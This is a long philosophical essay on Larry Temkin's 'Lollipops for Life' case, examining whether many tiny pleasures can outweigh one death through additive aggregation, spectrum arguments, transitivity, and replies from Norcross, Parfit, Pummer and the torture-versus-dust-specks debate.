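# Temkin's Lollipops for Life: can enough tiny pleasures outweigh a death?

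## The case and what it tests

Lollipops for Life is a thought experiment in ethics, devised by the American philosopher Larry Temkin. It compares two outcomes. In the first, a vast number of people each get a lick of a lollipop, but one innocent person suffers a terrible loss as a result. In the second, nobody gets a lick and that person comes to no harm. Temkin believes most people would say that the first outcome is not better, however many people get a lick. That judgment conflicts with a natural way of comparing outcomes, which is to add up everyone's gains and losses, because enough licks would then outweigh the one person's loss.

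Temkin (2009) used the case in *Aggregation within Lives* as one of two examples of problems with adding up benefits and harms across different people's lives. He returned to it in the second chapter of his book *Rethinking the Good* (2012). In a later article, *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, Temkin (2014) claims that however many people would each get one lick of a lollipop, the world is better without the licks if they unavoidably come with many years of "unbearable agony" for an innocent person, who then dies "a slow, lonely, miserable death".

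The word "unavoidably" means that nobody can both keep the licks and rescue the victim. Each person gets one lick, so no single gain is large. The number of people is not fixed, so a defender of the lollipops may make it as big as they like.

Other philosophers use a smaller loss. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, weighs the licks against saving one person from a premature death, with no years of agony beforehand. This version is a harder test for anyone who thinks no number of licks could be enough, because the victim loses less. The calculation below also uses death alone, mostly because it is easier to value. A related case, torture versus dust specks, involves only harms: torture for one person against a speck in the eye for each of a huge number of people.

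### Adding the lollipops up

Additive aggregation is the view that one values an outcome by adding up everyone's gains and losses. Suppose each of *n* people gains an amount *b*, and one person loses an amount *L*. The net change is *nb* − *L*, which is positive when *n* is larger than *L*/*b*. If *b* is above zero and *L* is finite, some *n* is always large enough.

Some invented figures illustrate the sum. Suppose death deprives the victim of fifty good years, or 18,250 good days. Suppose also that a whole lollipop, which is more generous than a lick, is worth a ten-thousandth of a good day, or about six seconds out of sixteen waking hours. Then 18,250 × 10,000 = 182.5 million lollipops, fewer than one for each person in Brazil, would exactly match the death, and one more would make the world with the lollipops better.

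Anyone who thinks a lollipop is worth less than six seconds of a good day can use a lower value. If each is worth a millionth of a good day, it takes 18.25 billion lollipops to match the death, more than twice the number of people now alive. One can also add the agony back in. If it lasts ten years and each day of it sets the victim back by a hundred good days, the loss grows by 365,000 days to 383,250, and at the original value it takes about 3.8 billion lollipops to match it. These changes move the threshold, sometimes a long way, but they never remove it. To conclude that no number is enough, one has to hold that a lick is worth exactly nothing, that the loss is infinite, or that the gains do not simply add.

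Extra concern for the victim does not block the argument either, at least in its usual form. Prioritarianism, a view that Temkin named, is roughly that the worse off someone is, the more it matters to improve their position. If each day the victim loses counts a thousand times as much as a day's worth of lollipop pleasure, the threshold rises from 182.5 million to 182.5 billion, but enough lollipops still outweigh the death. The same is true for any finite weight.

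Temkin calls the opposing view anti-additive aggregation. It holds that in some comparisons, small gains or losses do not add up to outweigh a great one, however many there are. In his review of *Rethinking the Good*, Kraut cites another of Temkin's examples, that it would be worse for fifty people to suffer a severe psychosis than for practically any number to catch a slight cold. Temkin does accept addition in other comparisons. He thinks that, other things equal, saving five people is better than saving one, and that when two benefits differ only slightly in size, the number of people who get them should often determine which is better. Accepting addition for close comparisons but rejecting it for distant ones leads to the spectrum argument, a chain of small steps from a death to a lollipop.

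### Keeping the test clean

People may quickly reject the lollipops for reasons unrelated to whether small pleasures can add up to outweigh a death. The most obvious reason is the belief that one must not kill an innocent person to benefit others. Many people hold this belief even about killings that would make things go better overall, so they can accept that the world with the lollipops is better and still refuse to kill for it.

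As Kraut explains, Temkin's principles concern which state of affairs is better once every relevant respect has been weighed. An impartial observer should hope for the better state of affairs. Whether a particular agent should bring it about is another question, and the answer may depend on what that agent owes the people involved. We can separate the two questions by removing the killer from the story. Suppose that, by some freak of nature, the lollipop licks and the death occur together or not at all, and a distant observer who cannot affect the outcome wonders which to hope for. If the observer should still hope for the world without lollipops, the reason cannot be a rule against killing.

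The case must also exclude side effects. If people were given 182.5 million real lollipops, a few would choke, and a few others would have a wretched afternoon turned around. The victim's family would grieve. Each of these effects matters much more than a lick of a lollipop, so the case has to stipulate that each person gets a moment's pleasure with no further effects and that the loss falls on the victim alone. Temkin makes similar stipulations in a related case about torture, where the victim afterwards takes a pill that erases the memory of it and suffers no lasting damage to body or brain.

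Readers who agree to ignore the victim's grieving family may still be influenced by it. This doubt has limited force here, because the excluded harms on the victim's side are finite, and an additive view would only require more lollipops to outweigh them.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

The other example in Temkin's 2009 article is the Repugnant Conclusion, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The conclusion is that for any population of ten billion or more people with excellent lives, there is some much larger possible population whose existence would be better, other things equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Additive aggregation implies this. If each excellent life is worth 100 units and each poor one a hundredth of a unit, a hundred trillion poor lives have the same total as ten billion excellent ones, a trillion units.

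The arithmetic is the same as in the lollipop sum, but Parfit's two populations can consist of entirely different people. Nobody in the huge population would then have been better off in the small one, because they would not have existed. Someone could therefore deny that the huge population is better on grounds that have little to do with aggregation. They might say, for instance, that creating a person does not benefit that person, so the hundred trillion poor lives add no benefits to the sum. Or they might object to the loss of everything excellent from the world.

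Lollipops for Life rules out both of these. The same people exist in either outcome, and the lives of those who get the licks can be as excellent as one likes apart from the lick. The Repugnant Conclusion, in turn, has no single person who bears the whole loss while everyone else benefits, which a critic might suspect is what troubles people about the lollipop case. Rendall notes in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons* that everyone in the high-quality population is equally well off, so an egalitarian has no complaint there, and the same can hold in the vast population. Yet most people resist adding up small benefits in that case too. Because the two cases have such different distractions, it is more likely that people object to the adding up itself.

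### One life or many

A popular explanation of the resistance to letting tiny pleasures outweigh a death appeals to the separateness of persons. It is sensible to put up with the dentist's drill now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarianism treats a whole society this way and accepts a loss to some people for larger gains to others. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), objected that a society is not one big person but separate individuals, one of whom suffers while others gain. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued similarly that a minor headache in each of many heads "does not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine".

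On this explanation the trouble with the lollipops is that they go to different people. Nobody ever has 182.5 million lollipops' worth of pleasure.

Temkin thinks this gets the source of the resistance wrong, or at least its extent. If the boundary between persons were the obstacle, adding should work within a single life. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought it did. On his account of self-interest, the value of a life to the person living it is the sum of the value of its parts. Temkin complains that Rawls and Nozick did not challenge that account, though he allows that they may have granted it only for the sake of argument.

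His main counterexample comes from J. M. E. McTaggart, a Cambridge philosopher of the early twentieth century. It compares a million-year human life of great flourishing with an oyster-like life that contains almost nothing except a very faint pleasure. If each year of flourishing is worth 1,000 units and each oyster year a thousandth of a unit (figures again invented), the flourishing life totals a billion units, and the oyster-like life passes it after a trillion years. Temkin calls this result the Single Life Repugnant Conclusion. Most people, he says, firmly believe that the flourishing life would be better for the one who lives it, no matter how long the oyster-like life lasts. Each life involves only one person, so the separateness of persons cannot account for that judgment.

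Rendall discusses a case similar to McTaggart's oyster, a version of Parfit's in which one chooses between a hundred wonderful years and an eternity whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. He expects most people to take the hundred years, but reports that Noah Lemos would rather have thirty more drab years than one more minute of ecstasy. Rendall thinks people will not trade away a satisfactory life for any quantity of potatoes, because a life without plans or projects is a failure however long it lasts. That seems right about the oyster's life too. But the people who get the licks also have ordinary lives, so McTaggart's case matches the lollipops less closely than it first appears to.

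Another of Temkin's cases fits better. It compares two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of excruciating torture. The other is the same except that it has sixteen bites a month and no torture. Almost everyone prefers the life with the extra bite, however long it lasts. In an audience of about forty at the 2012 lecture, one person disagreed, and Temkin estimates that well over 95 per cent of the thousands he has asked agree with the majority. Shows of hands at philosophy lectures are weak evidence, but this result is very lopsided. The extra bite, like the lick, is a small addition to an otherwise normal life, and the same person would bear either the bites or the torture.

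Temkin also suggests that discussions of the separateness of persons have conflated two issues, compensation and moral balancing. Compensation is about whether the person who bears a loss gets something that makes up for it. The lollipop victim plainly does not, since they receive none of the pleasure. Balancing is about whether the goods in an outcome outweigh the bads, which a lack of compensation does not settle. When rescuers save five people and have to leave a sixth to die, nothing compensates the sixth, yet most people still think it better that five live than that one does. Conversely, the person with the mosquito bites would receive every benefit of avoiding them, so compensation is at least possible, but a lifetime of slightly fewer bites does not seem to outweigh two years of torture. The separateness of persons therefore explains why the lollipop victim goes uncompensated, but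 showing that the lollipops cannot outweigh the victim's death takes a further argument.

But separateness may still play a part, despite the single-life cases, because resistance to adding could have one source within a life and another between lives. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that well-being within a life is not additive because the value of a period depends on the order and structure of its events. A life that starts in hardship and improves differs in value from one that declines into hardship, even if the good and bad moments are the same. The licks of a hundred million strangers have no such structure. Rendall defends carrying judgments over from one life to many, but only when everyone within each of the compared worlds is about equally well off. The world with the lollipops does not meet that condition, since one person is in agony while millions are doing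 fine.

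## The chain of small steps from a death to a lollipop

Most people who reject the lollipops still think that numbers matter when two benefits are close in size. Temkin states each half of this view as a principle. *Vaulting Intuition* (Voorhoeve 2013) quotes both in full. On the First Standard View, a lesser benefit for more people is in general better than a greater benefit for fewer, as long as "sufficiently" more people get it and neither the benefits nor the people's starting points differ "too" much. This principle applies to neighbouring steps in the chain. Kraut imagines a large group whose cancer goes into remission and a smaller group who recover from a slightly more serious cancer. If the large group is large enough, its recovery is the better outcome.

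According to the Second Standard View, when one kind of benefit is high enough in quality and another is low enough, it is better for a relatively small number of people to get the higher one than for virtually any number of similarly placed people to get the lower one. This principle applies to benefits that are far apart in quality, such as a life and a lick of a lollipop. Kraut points out that the two principles do not conflict so far, because they apply to different cases.

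The conflict comes from transitivity, the principle that when one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is also better than the third. "Taller than" is transitive. In baseball, though, the first-place team may always beat the second, the second always beat the third, and the third always beat the first, so "consistently beats" is not transitive. Most people assume that "better, all things considered" works like "taller than". If it does, a series of comparisons between similar outcomes settles how two very different outcomes compare.

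### From one life to ten billion licks

Temkin's many-person chain, as Voorhoeve describes it, starts with curing one young person of a terminal illness. The next step is curing a larger number of people of quadriplegia, then a still larger number of something slightly less bad, and so on until a very large number of people avoid a headache. That chain has no fixed numbers and no lollipops. The version below is a reconstruction that uses invented harms and figures, multiplies the number of people by ten at each step, and ends with a lollipop.

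| Outcome | People who benefit | What each of them avoids |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | death |
| A2 | 10 | quadriplegia |
| A3 | 100 | paraplegia |
| A4 | 1,000 | losing a leg |
| A5 | 10,000 | losing a foot |
| A6 | 100,000 | a permanent limp |
| A7 | 1 million | a broken leg |
| A8 | 10 million | a badly sprained ankle |
| A9 | 100 million | a day of migraine |
| A10 | 1 billion | a mild headache |
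| A11 | 10 billion | missing a lick of a lollipop |

Only one of these groups can get its benefit. Comparing A1 with A2 means asking whether an impartial observer should hope that the one person lives and ten others become quadriplegic, or that the one dies and the ten stay well.

Readers who think ten cases of quadriplegia are not as bad as a death can use a hundred or a thousand, since the First Standard View requires only that some number is large enough. Those who think some of the gaps are too wide to count as slight can insert more steps. Kraut discusses a chain of Temkin's that keeps to a single illness, so its steps are more even. It compares ten people with a level eight depression, who are very seriously depressed six days a week on average, with fifty people with a level seven depression, which is a little milder and takes up five days a week. If fifty people do not seem enough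 to outweigh ten, Kraut suggests using one or two thousand. The chain runs down to an enormous population who feel "pretty down" once a month.

The step from A10 to A11 needs a new assumption, that a mild pleasure for enough people can outweigh relief from a mild pain for fewer. Every earlier step trades relief from one harm against relief from another, but a lick of a lollipop is a pleasure. Someone who thinks that relieving pain always comes before giving pleasure will stop at the headaches. That seems a rather extreme view when the pain is this mild, and one could make the step smaller by first imagining people with a faintly bitter taste that a lick would remove. But anyone who stops at A10 still has to explain how a billion headaches could outweigh a death, which most people who reject the lollipops would find no easier to accept.

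### The contradiction

With these outcomes the argument runs as follows.

1. A2 is better than A1, by the First Standard View.
2. A3 is better than A2, by the same principle.
3. Each later outcome is better than the one before it, up to A11, which is better than A10.
4. From lines 1 and 2, by transitivity, A3 is better than A1.
5. Eight more uses of transitivity, with the comparisons in line 3, give the result that A11 is better than A1.
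6. A1 is better than A11, by the Second Standard View.
7. So A1 and A11 are each better than the other, which is impossible.

Line 7 also relies on the principle that two outcomes cannot each be better than the other, all things considered. Kraut finds it hard to believe that this principle has exceptions.

The argument also works only if the chain reaches the bottom in a finite number of steps. This can fail if the steps keep shrinking. A pain that falls from 10 to 9, then to 8.5, then to 8.25, with each drop half the size of the last, never gets below 8. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, therefore fixes at the start what counts as a "slight" difference throughout the chain.

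Unlike the sum of 182.5 million lollipops, this argument works without assuming that benefits add up or putting a value on a lick or a life. An opponent of adding may well accept the first ten comparisons. But to deny that ten billion licks are better than saving a life, they have to reject one of those ten comparisons or transitivity.

### Torture and mosquito bites

The first spectrum argument against transitivity concerned a single person. Temkin credits it to the philosopher Stuart Rachels, who developed it in 1993 after an earlier article by Temkin had started him thinking about intransitivity. According to Pummer, Parfit had already explored spectrum arguments but never used them against transitivity.

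Temkin introduces his version by asking whether it would be better to have a pain of a certain intensity for a certain time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Everyone at his 2012 lecture chose the shorter, more intense pain. He had not specified how intense the pains were or how long they lasted, and he thinks he did not need to, because the answer seems to hold for any intensity and duration.

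The chain starts with the life that has fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture. In the next life the pain is slightly less intense but lasts two, three or five times as long, and so on down the chain. In the last life the extra pain is no worse than one more bite a month, but it lasts for much or all of a very long life. Nebel, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2017), follows Temkin in assuming that the lives in such a chain are all equally long, so that none is better or worse simply for lasting longer.

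Because these are pains, each step makes the life worse. By transitivity, the life with two years of torture is better than the life with sixteen bites a month. Yet almost everyone Temkin has asked prefers the sixteen bites.

### The bald man

Many philosophers suspect that the chain is a version of an ancient puzzle, the sorites. A man who is not bald does not become bald by losing one hair. If that is always true, he can lose all his hairs one by one and still not be bald. Something is clearly wrong with that argument, even if it is hard to say what, and perhaps the same thing is wrong with the chain.

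According to Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Temkin replies that the sorites treats insignificant differences as no differences at all. It is true that one hair makes no *significant* difference to whether someone is bald, but many insignificant differences can add up to a large one. The stronger premise, that one hair makes no difference at all, is false. Temkin thinks the chain can't be answered this way, because morality, unlike language, is not a matter of convention. Pummer's *Sorites on What Matters* quotes a related point from Parfit, that each step in a sorites supposedly makes no difference, while each step in a spectrum argument supposedly makes things better.

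Kraut thinks Temkin is completely successful here. One way out of the bald man puzzle is to say that a single hair can sometimes separate the bald from the rest. The parallel move would be to deny the First Standard View, but Kraut says it would be absurd to do that because of a fact about hair. A critic needs a reason that concerns benefits and harms. The critic could reject the First Standard View to save transitivity, but Temkin has no objection to that, since he insists only that we must give up at least one of the conflicting claims.

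I find this reply good as far as it goes, but Pummer shows that a close relative of the chain is a sorites. Pummer's example involves pain, but it also applies to the lollipops if we compare every outcome with the death. Suppose that whenever sparing enough people some harm would be better than saving the one life, sparing enough people a slightly smaller harm would also be better than saving it. We can start with quadriplegia and apply this premise repeatedly until we reach the lollipops, without assuming transitivity. Pummer argues that anyone who accepts the steps of the original chain should accept this premise. If so, giving up transitivity is not enough to protect the belief that no number of lollipops could outweigh a death.

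In the later paper, Pummer argues that drawing a line to block this version is different from drawing one to block the bald man argument. Someone who draws an arbitrary line between heaps of sand and smaller collections has only chosen how to describe the sand, but whether one outcome is better than another does not depend on a choice of description. A line in the lollipop chain would mean that enough people avoiding one harm could outweigh a death, while no number of people avoiding a very slightly smaller harm could. It is puzzling how so small a difference could matter so much.

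Knapp (2007), in *Trading Quality for Quantity*, offers a way to avoid a sharp line. He thinks judgments like Temkin's about torture depend on differences in kind, such as the difference between torturous pain and mere discomfort. These differences have borderline cases, and where an option is a borderline case, Knapp argues, one can neither assert nor deny that it is better than another. One could then decline to assert some of the middle steps without rejecting transitivity. This reason is at least about harms rather than baldness. But the middle steps look as obvious as the others. Someone might well hesitate between sparing 100,000 people a permanent limp and sparing 10,000 people the loss of a foot, but it is much harder to see why anyone would hesitate if the limps numbered ten million.

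### Vague principles

Voorhoeve objects that the Standard Views are too vague to produce a contradiction. Temkin does not define "sufficiently low", "sufficiently high", "relatively small number" or "virtually any number". If the Second Standard View covers only *virtually* any number, ten billion might be one of the exceptions, and line 6 would not follow.

Voorhoeve himself offers a fix, saying it would have been enough to claim that curing one young person of a terminal illness is better than saving any number of people from a headache. Temkin's judgment about the lollipops has the same form, since he holds it no matter how many people get a lick.

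The First Standard View needs similar treatment, because it holds only "in general" and one exception among the ten steps would break the chain. For pains, Pummer replaces it with the claim that however long a pain lasts, a slightly milder pain would be worse if it lasted long enough. Pummer proves that the argument is valid given this claim and a finite series of intensities.

The repaired principles are less modest than the Standard Views. Kraut finds the Standard Views easier to accept than the necessity of transitivity partly because of their modesty, since they hold only that certain trade-offs are *sometimes* desirable or undesirable. However, the contradiction in the table doesn't require general principles. Ten particular judgments about neighbouring rows, one judgment about a life and ten billion licks, and transitivity are enough, and none of those judgments relies on a phrase like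 "sufficiently low" or "virtually any number". A general claim about "any number" is necessary only because a critic may demand larger numbers at some steps, which would change the number of licks at the end.

### Impossibly long lives

The one-person chain, unlike the many-person chain, has the problem that lives soon become absurdly long if each step lowers the pain only slightly and at least doubles its length. Knapp mentions lives of 10^50 years. In one of Temkin's examples, which Voorhoeve quotes, a pain of −597 for two years is replaced by a pain of −596 for four. After 33 such steps, the pain would last about 17 billion years, longer than the age of the universe, and would still be at −564.

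Voorhoeve doubts that anyone's judgments about such lives are worth much. He cites the philosopher David Lewis, who argued that remaining the same person over time requires links of memory and of similar beliefs, values and aims. Someone who lived as long as Methuselah and changed as people ordinarily do would lose too many of these links to remain the same person, so it is unclear whether someone facing the torture now has any self-interested reason to care about bites in the distant future. Voorhoeve concludes that the painful episodes should not last much longer than a normal life.

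Temkin replies with an analogy. A man of 5 feet 2 inches is very short and a man of 6 feet 4 inches is very tall, but seven steps of two inches lead from one to the other. If seven fairly small steps also led from torture to the mild discomfort of a mosquito bite, and the time doubled at each step, the chain would run from one year of torture to 128 years of that discomfort. Voorhoeve answers that Temkin does nothing to support the analogy, and that it shows only that one might get from torture by a short man to torture by a tall man in seven small steps.

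The joke is fair, and arithmetic supports it. Suppose the discomfort of a bite rates 1 point and torture 597, in line with Temkin's illustrative scale. Seven equal steps would then each remove about 85 points. The last would replace 64 years at 86 points with 128 years at 1 point, which is plainly better, so the chain breaks there. Changing the sizes of the steps does not help. One year at 597 points totals 597, while 128 years at 1 point total only 128, so even someone who just multiplied intensity by time would prefer the bites. The short chain produces a conflict only if torture is less than 128 times as bad as a bite, which is hard to believe.

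This objection seriously weakens the one-person chain but is much less of a problem for the lollipop case. Temkin points out that similar arguments arise with many people who all live at the same time. Nobody in the table has to live longer than usual, so the identity of the people who benefit is not in doubt. The numbers may still become enormous, since fifty tenfold steps would require 10^50 people, and whether anyone can judge such numbers reliably is partly a question for psychology.

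### Temkin's change of mind

For many years Temkin argued that spectrum arguments gave good reason to conclude that "better than", all things considered, is not transitive. He now thinks this went too far, and calls his earlier way of putting it "misleading, at best" in a passage of *Rethinking the Good* that Pummer quotes. On his present view, the arguments are a series of impossibility arguments, which show that certain attractive premises, including transitivity and the two Standard Views, cannot all be true.

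Temkin does not say which to drop. He thinks transitivity could fail if an outcome's value can depend on what one compares it with, but he is reluctant to accept how much this would upset theories of rational choice. He compares himself to a juggler who cannot keep all of his valuable, fragile balls in the air. The juggler lets one fall, cannot bear to lose it, catches it and lets another go instead, until he is dropping the first one again.

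## The answer that enough lollipops outweigh the death

An aggregationist, who thinks that small benefits to enough people can outweigh any finite loss, would tell Temkin's juggler to drop the Second Standard View. The aggregationist accepts that the steps of the chain are correct and that "better than" is transitive, and so concludes that ten billion licks (or whatever larger number the steps require) are better than saving one life. Most people find that conclusion awful, so its defenders try to show that we already accept things very like it.

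### Headaches for a life

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends a similar conclusion about headaches. In his example, a vast number of people have fairly minor headaches that will last another hour unless one innocent person dies. Norcross argues that for some finite number of headaches, the death is the lesser evil. He is writing for consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, so he also concludes that killing the person would be permissible. Only his claim that the death is the lesser evil matters for the lollipops.

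Norcross starts at the bottom of a chain like the one in the table and works up. Hardly anyone believes that one mildly sprained ankle is worse than billions of headaches. He concludes that enough headaches outweigh a sprain, enough sprains outweigh a broken ankle, and so on up to some terrible mutilation and then death. Anyone who accepts every step but the last has to say that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Norcross thinks rejecting an earlier step is even less plausible.

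Norcross also attacks Temkin's early explanation, given in 1996, that lives have "lexical priority over lollipop licks", meaning that no amount of licks can make up for a life. Temkin illustrated this with a scale of badness on which two years of torture might score 7, while a hangnail never scores more than 1, however long it lasts. Norcross replies that these scores cannot fit the steps. If each life in the chain is worse than the one before, its score must be higher, so the hangnail at the end must score more than 7. Likewise, if saving a life scores 7 for goodness and every step down the table is an improvement, the licks must score more than 7. This is a good objection to giving each outcome one fixed score, but it doesn't show which of Temkin's judgments is mistaken.

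### Speed limits

Norcross thinks that most of us already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year. Few people believe the United States is obliged to impose one, although higher limits mostly provide convenience. For anyone who does support a 50 mph limit, the same argument can be made with a limit of 40, then 30, and then with the abolition of private cars.

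He goes through eight possible differences between the speed limit and the headaches and finds that none of them justifies treating the two differently. Some concern killing and intention, which are irrelevant to the lollipops if a freak of nature causes the death. Others do bear on the case:

- Nobody knows who the victims of higher limits are. But a law to execute two voters chosen at random is no better than a law to execute Fred and Barney.
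- Drivers accept the risk and share the benefits. But some victims are children with no say in the matter, and others die from the pollution that comes with burning more fuel.
- Higher limits might not cost any lives. But few people would feel better about the headaches if the victim only had to play Russian roulette, using a revolver with a thousand chambers and one of them empty.

These replies are mostly convincing, but the benefits of speed are not very small, which weakens the comparison. A driver who saves five minutes a day saves thirty hours a year, and faster roads also get people to jobs and hospitals. Someone could approve of a 70 mph limit because each driver gains a fair amount over the years, and still deny that any number of trivial gains outweighs a death.

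### A one-in-a-billion chance of death

We can use risk to make the comparison without giving anyone more than a lick. Suppose a billion people can each have a lick that carries a one-in-a-billion chance of death. At one road death per 100 million miles driven, which is close to the American rate, driving 176 yards carries the same risk, and people drive much further than that for sweets. On the invented figures used earlier, the risk shortens each person's expected good life by about one second, while even a lick worth half a lollipop is equivalent to gaining about three seconds, so it seems sensible for each of them to accept.

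If they all accept and the risks are independent, the expected number of deaths is one, though there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies. A lottery that picks exactly one victim removes the chance that nobody dies and leaves each person's risk the same. The result is Lollipops for Life, with one death and a billion licks.

The usual reply is that accepting a small risk differs from accepting a certain death. This may mean that people ignore tiny risks instead of weighing them, in which case their willingness to take such risks proves little. This is partly right, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Someone who has one of these licks every day for eighty years has 29,200 licks, and a total risk of death of about 1 in 34,000. Few people would give up sweets for life to avoid that risk, even after thinking it over, although a lifetime of sweets is no longer a trivial benefit.

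A better version of the reply distinguishes the bet from its result. Each person judges the bet by what it offers them, without knowing who will die. An impartial observer does not need to know who will die, because it makes no difference to how good the outcome is. The observer can foresee one death and a billion licks, and can consistently hope that the lottery never takes place. But this position is uncomfortable, because the observer's hope goes against what each of the billion people has reason to want for themselves. The risk argument makes it much harder to deny that the licks outweigh the death, though it does not prove that they do.

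### Taking turns

In *Justifiability to Each Person* (2003), Derek Parfit gives an argument that involves no risk. Suppose we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. Now imagine a community of just over a million people, where each person is once the candidate for the year. If we choose the year every time, everyone gets one extra year, whereas choosing the minutes every time would give everyone about a million minutes, or 1.9 years. Always choosing the year therefore leaves everyone worse off.

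One might object that harmless acts can add up to a harmful series, as when someone takes fifty doses of a painkiller in an hour, each of which would be safe alone. But the doses interact in the body, whereas a year of life is worth as much to Bob whether or not Jim also gets one. An opponent of adding could answer that the minutes interact morally, because one choice gives nobody more than a minute, while a million choices give each person nearly two years, which is far from trivial. This position is consistent, but it makes the right choice today depend on how many similar choices people make before and after it.

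The argument does not apply directly to the lollipops, because people who have died cannot enjoy the later ones. If a million people take turns dying so that the survivors can each have a lick, the first victim gets no licks, the last gets 999,999, and all of them die. If they had refused the licks every time, they would all have stayed alive. A larger population gives more licks only to the late victims.

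We can try to repair the argument by taking only the last year of each person's life. If a lollipop is worth a ten-thousandth of a good day, a year is worth 3.65 million lollipops. In a community of ten million, each person would lose one year and get almost ten million lollipops, worth about 2.7 years at that rate. Spread over fifty years, that is 548 lollipops a day, which nobody wants. The minutes in Parfit's argument add up to more of what each person gives up, whereas the lollipops don't. His argument is strong against a general ban on adding small benefits, but anyone who already denies that enough oyster-like pleasure is better than a flourishing life can resist the lollipop version.

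### Torture and dust specks

In the best-known popular case of this kind, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) asks in *Torture vs. Dust Specks* whether it would be better for one person to be horribly tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a dust speck in the eye, just irritating enough to notice before they blink it away.

The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of only four threes is a number with about 3.6 trillion digits.

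Yudkowsky's post says only that the answer seems obvious, but he favours the torture. The argument for it is a spectrum argument. It is better for one person to suffer fifty years of torture than for a huge number of people to each suffer one second less, and so on down to the speck. Fifty years contain about 1.6 billion seconds. If each one-second step multiplied the number of people by 10^100, the final number would have about 158 billion digits. That is tiny beside 3^^^3, so nobody can object that the chain runs out of people.

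A reader's reply, *How bad is the torture option?*, calculates how many specks in the eye would be as bad as the torture. It supposes that people have ten experiences a second and that a moment of torture is 524,288 times as bad as a speck. On those assumptions, about 8 quadrillion specks would match the torture, though the reply drops a factor of ten in its own arithmetic. The calculation assumes that specks in different eyes add up, so it is no argument against someone who denies this.

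A cleverer argument, slightly tidied here, appears in *Seq Rerun: Torture vs. Dust Specks*, a 2011 discussion of the case. A trillion people stand in a row. The first has 0 units of pain, the second has 1, and so on up to 999,999,999,999. If everyone gets one more unit, the row contains every number from 1 to a trillion. The same is true if the first person instead gets a trillion units and the others get nothing extra. The outcomes differ only in who has which amount, so an impartial observer should be indifferent between them, and the argument reaches this conclusion without adding one person's pain to another's.

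The argument also works with lengths of life. Suppose a row of people have anything from no time to fifty years left to live, at intervals of six seconds. If the person with fifty years dies now and everyone else gets six more seconds, the row contains the same lengths of life as before. So six seconds each for enough people can match fifty years for one, at least in this unusual population. Extending this to lollipops requires only the premise that a lollipop is worth six seconds of life, and people willingly spend longer than that unwrapping one. This seems a better argument than Parfit's here. Its main limitation is that many people in the row are close to death, while those who get the lollipops may all have long and excellent lives ahead. Someone who thinks the value of a small gain depends on how everyone else is doing can accept the result for the row but reject it for the lollipops.

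*Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) again defends choosing the torture. One commenter objects that specks in different eyes "never 'meet' to form a collective mountain of pain". This is Taurek's point about headaches, and nobody does feel the total. But nobody experiences the total of five deaths either, and most people still think five deaths are worse than one. Another commenter asks whether it would be better to spend ten years in annoying pain than to run a 1 in 10^100 risk of excruciating pain for a tenth of a second. Those who think that no amount of annoying pain is as bad as any excruciating pain have to say yes or explain why their ranking doesn't apply when the risk is small.

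Other readers reply that harms come in levels and no number of specks reaches the level of torture, or that a speck is too slight to count at all. The chain is a problem for the first reply, because a boundary between levels has to fall between two very similar harms. The second is more plausible for a barely noticeable irritation than for a lollipop, which people enjoy.

The lollipop case also weighs pleasure against harm, while specks and torture are both harms. Someone who gives relieving suffering priority over pleasure could consistently agree that enough specks are worse than torture and still hold that no amount of lollipop pleasure makes up for a death preceded by years of agony. This priority is a weaker reason to reject the lollipops in the version without the agony, since a painless death is bad mainly because of the good life it takes away.

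### How far to trust the intuition

Aggregationists also argue that the intuition against the lollipops is unreliable. In a follow-up post, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky discusses Paul Gowder's objection that utilitarianism rests on intuitions just as much as the preference for specks does. The objection seems right, so aggregationists need a reason to distrust one intuition more than the others.

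Temkin estimates from informal polls that over 95 per cent of people choose the shorter, slightly more intense pain, and that over 95 per cent choose the extra mosquito bite. If both figures are right, at least 90 per cent give both answers, which together conflict with transitivity. But both questions concern pain within one life.

In *The Tyranny Puzzle in Welfare Economics*, Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) gave respondents in London and Norway a questionnaire about income trade-offs between people. In one scenario, people on £50,000 a year each lose £1 so that someone on £10,000 can have more. In another, the poorer person loses £1 so that others can gain £100 each. Majorities rejected giving the worst off absolute priority, and majorities also rejected sacrificing the worst off for small gains to many well-off people. Voorhoeve cites the study against Temkin because only a minority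 accepted both adding up benefits in some cases and refusing to add them up in others, as Temkin's chain requires. Both descriptions can be true, since the people who belong to both majorities may be only a minority of respondents. The £1 losses in these scenarios are also far smaller than the loss of a life.

People's reactions to large numbers give more reason for doubt. Voorhoeve cites psychological research by Paul Slovic and others which found that people undervalue saving large numbers from harm. He also cites John Broome's doubts about intuitions in such cases. Michael Huemer, in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), adds that we are bad at judging how very small amounts add up. These doubts mainly affect the comparison between the death and ten billion licks. The steps involve large numbers too, but it is easier to see that one group is ten times the size of another than to imagine ten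 billion people.

Norcross makes a similar complaint about Temkin's long lives. Two years of torture in a life of 32 million years is the same proportion as 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years. Spread out, that would be ten seconds of torture every five years, and Norcross thinks a lifelong hangnail would clearly be worse. But his example assumes that shrinking both pains by the same factor leaves the comparison unchanged, which someone who opposes adding up pains would deny.

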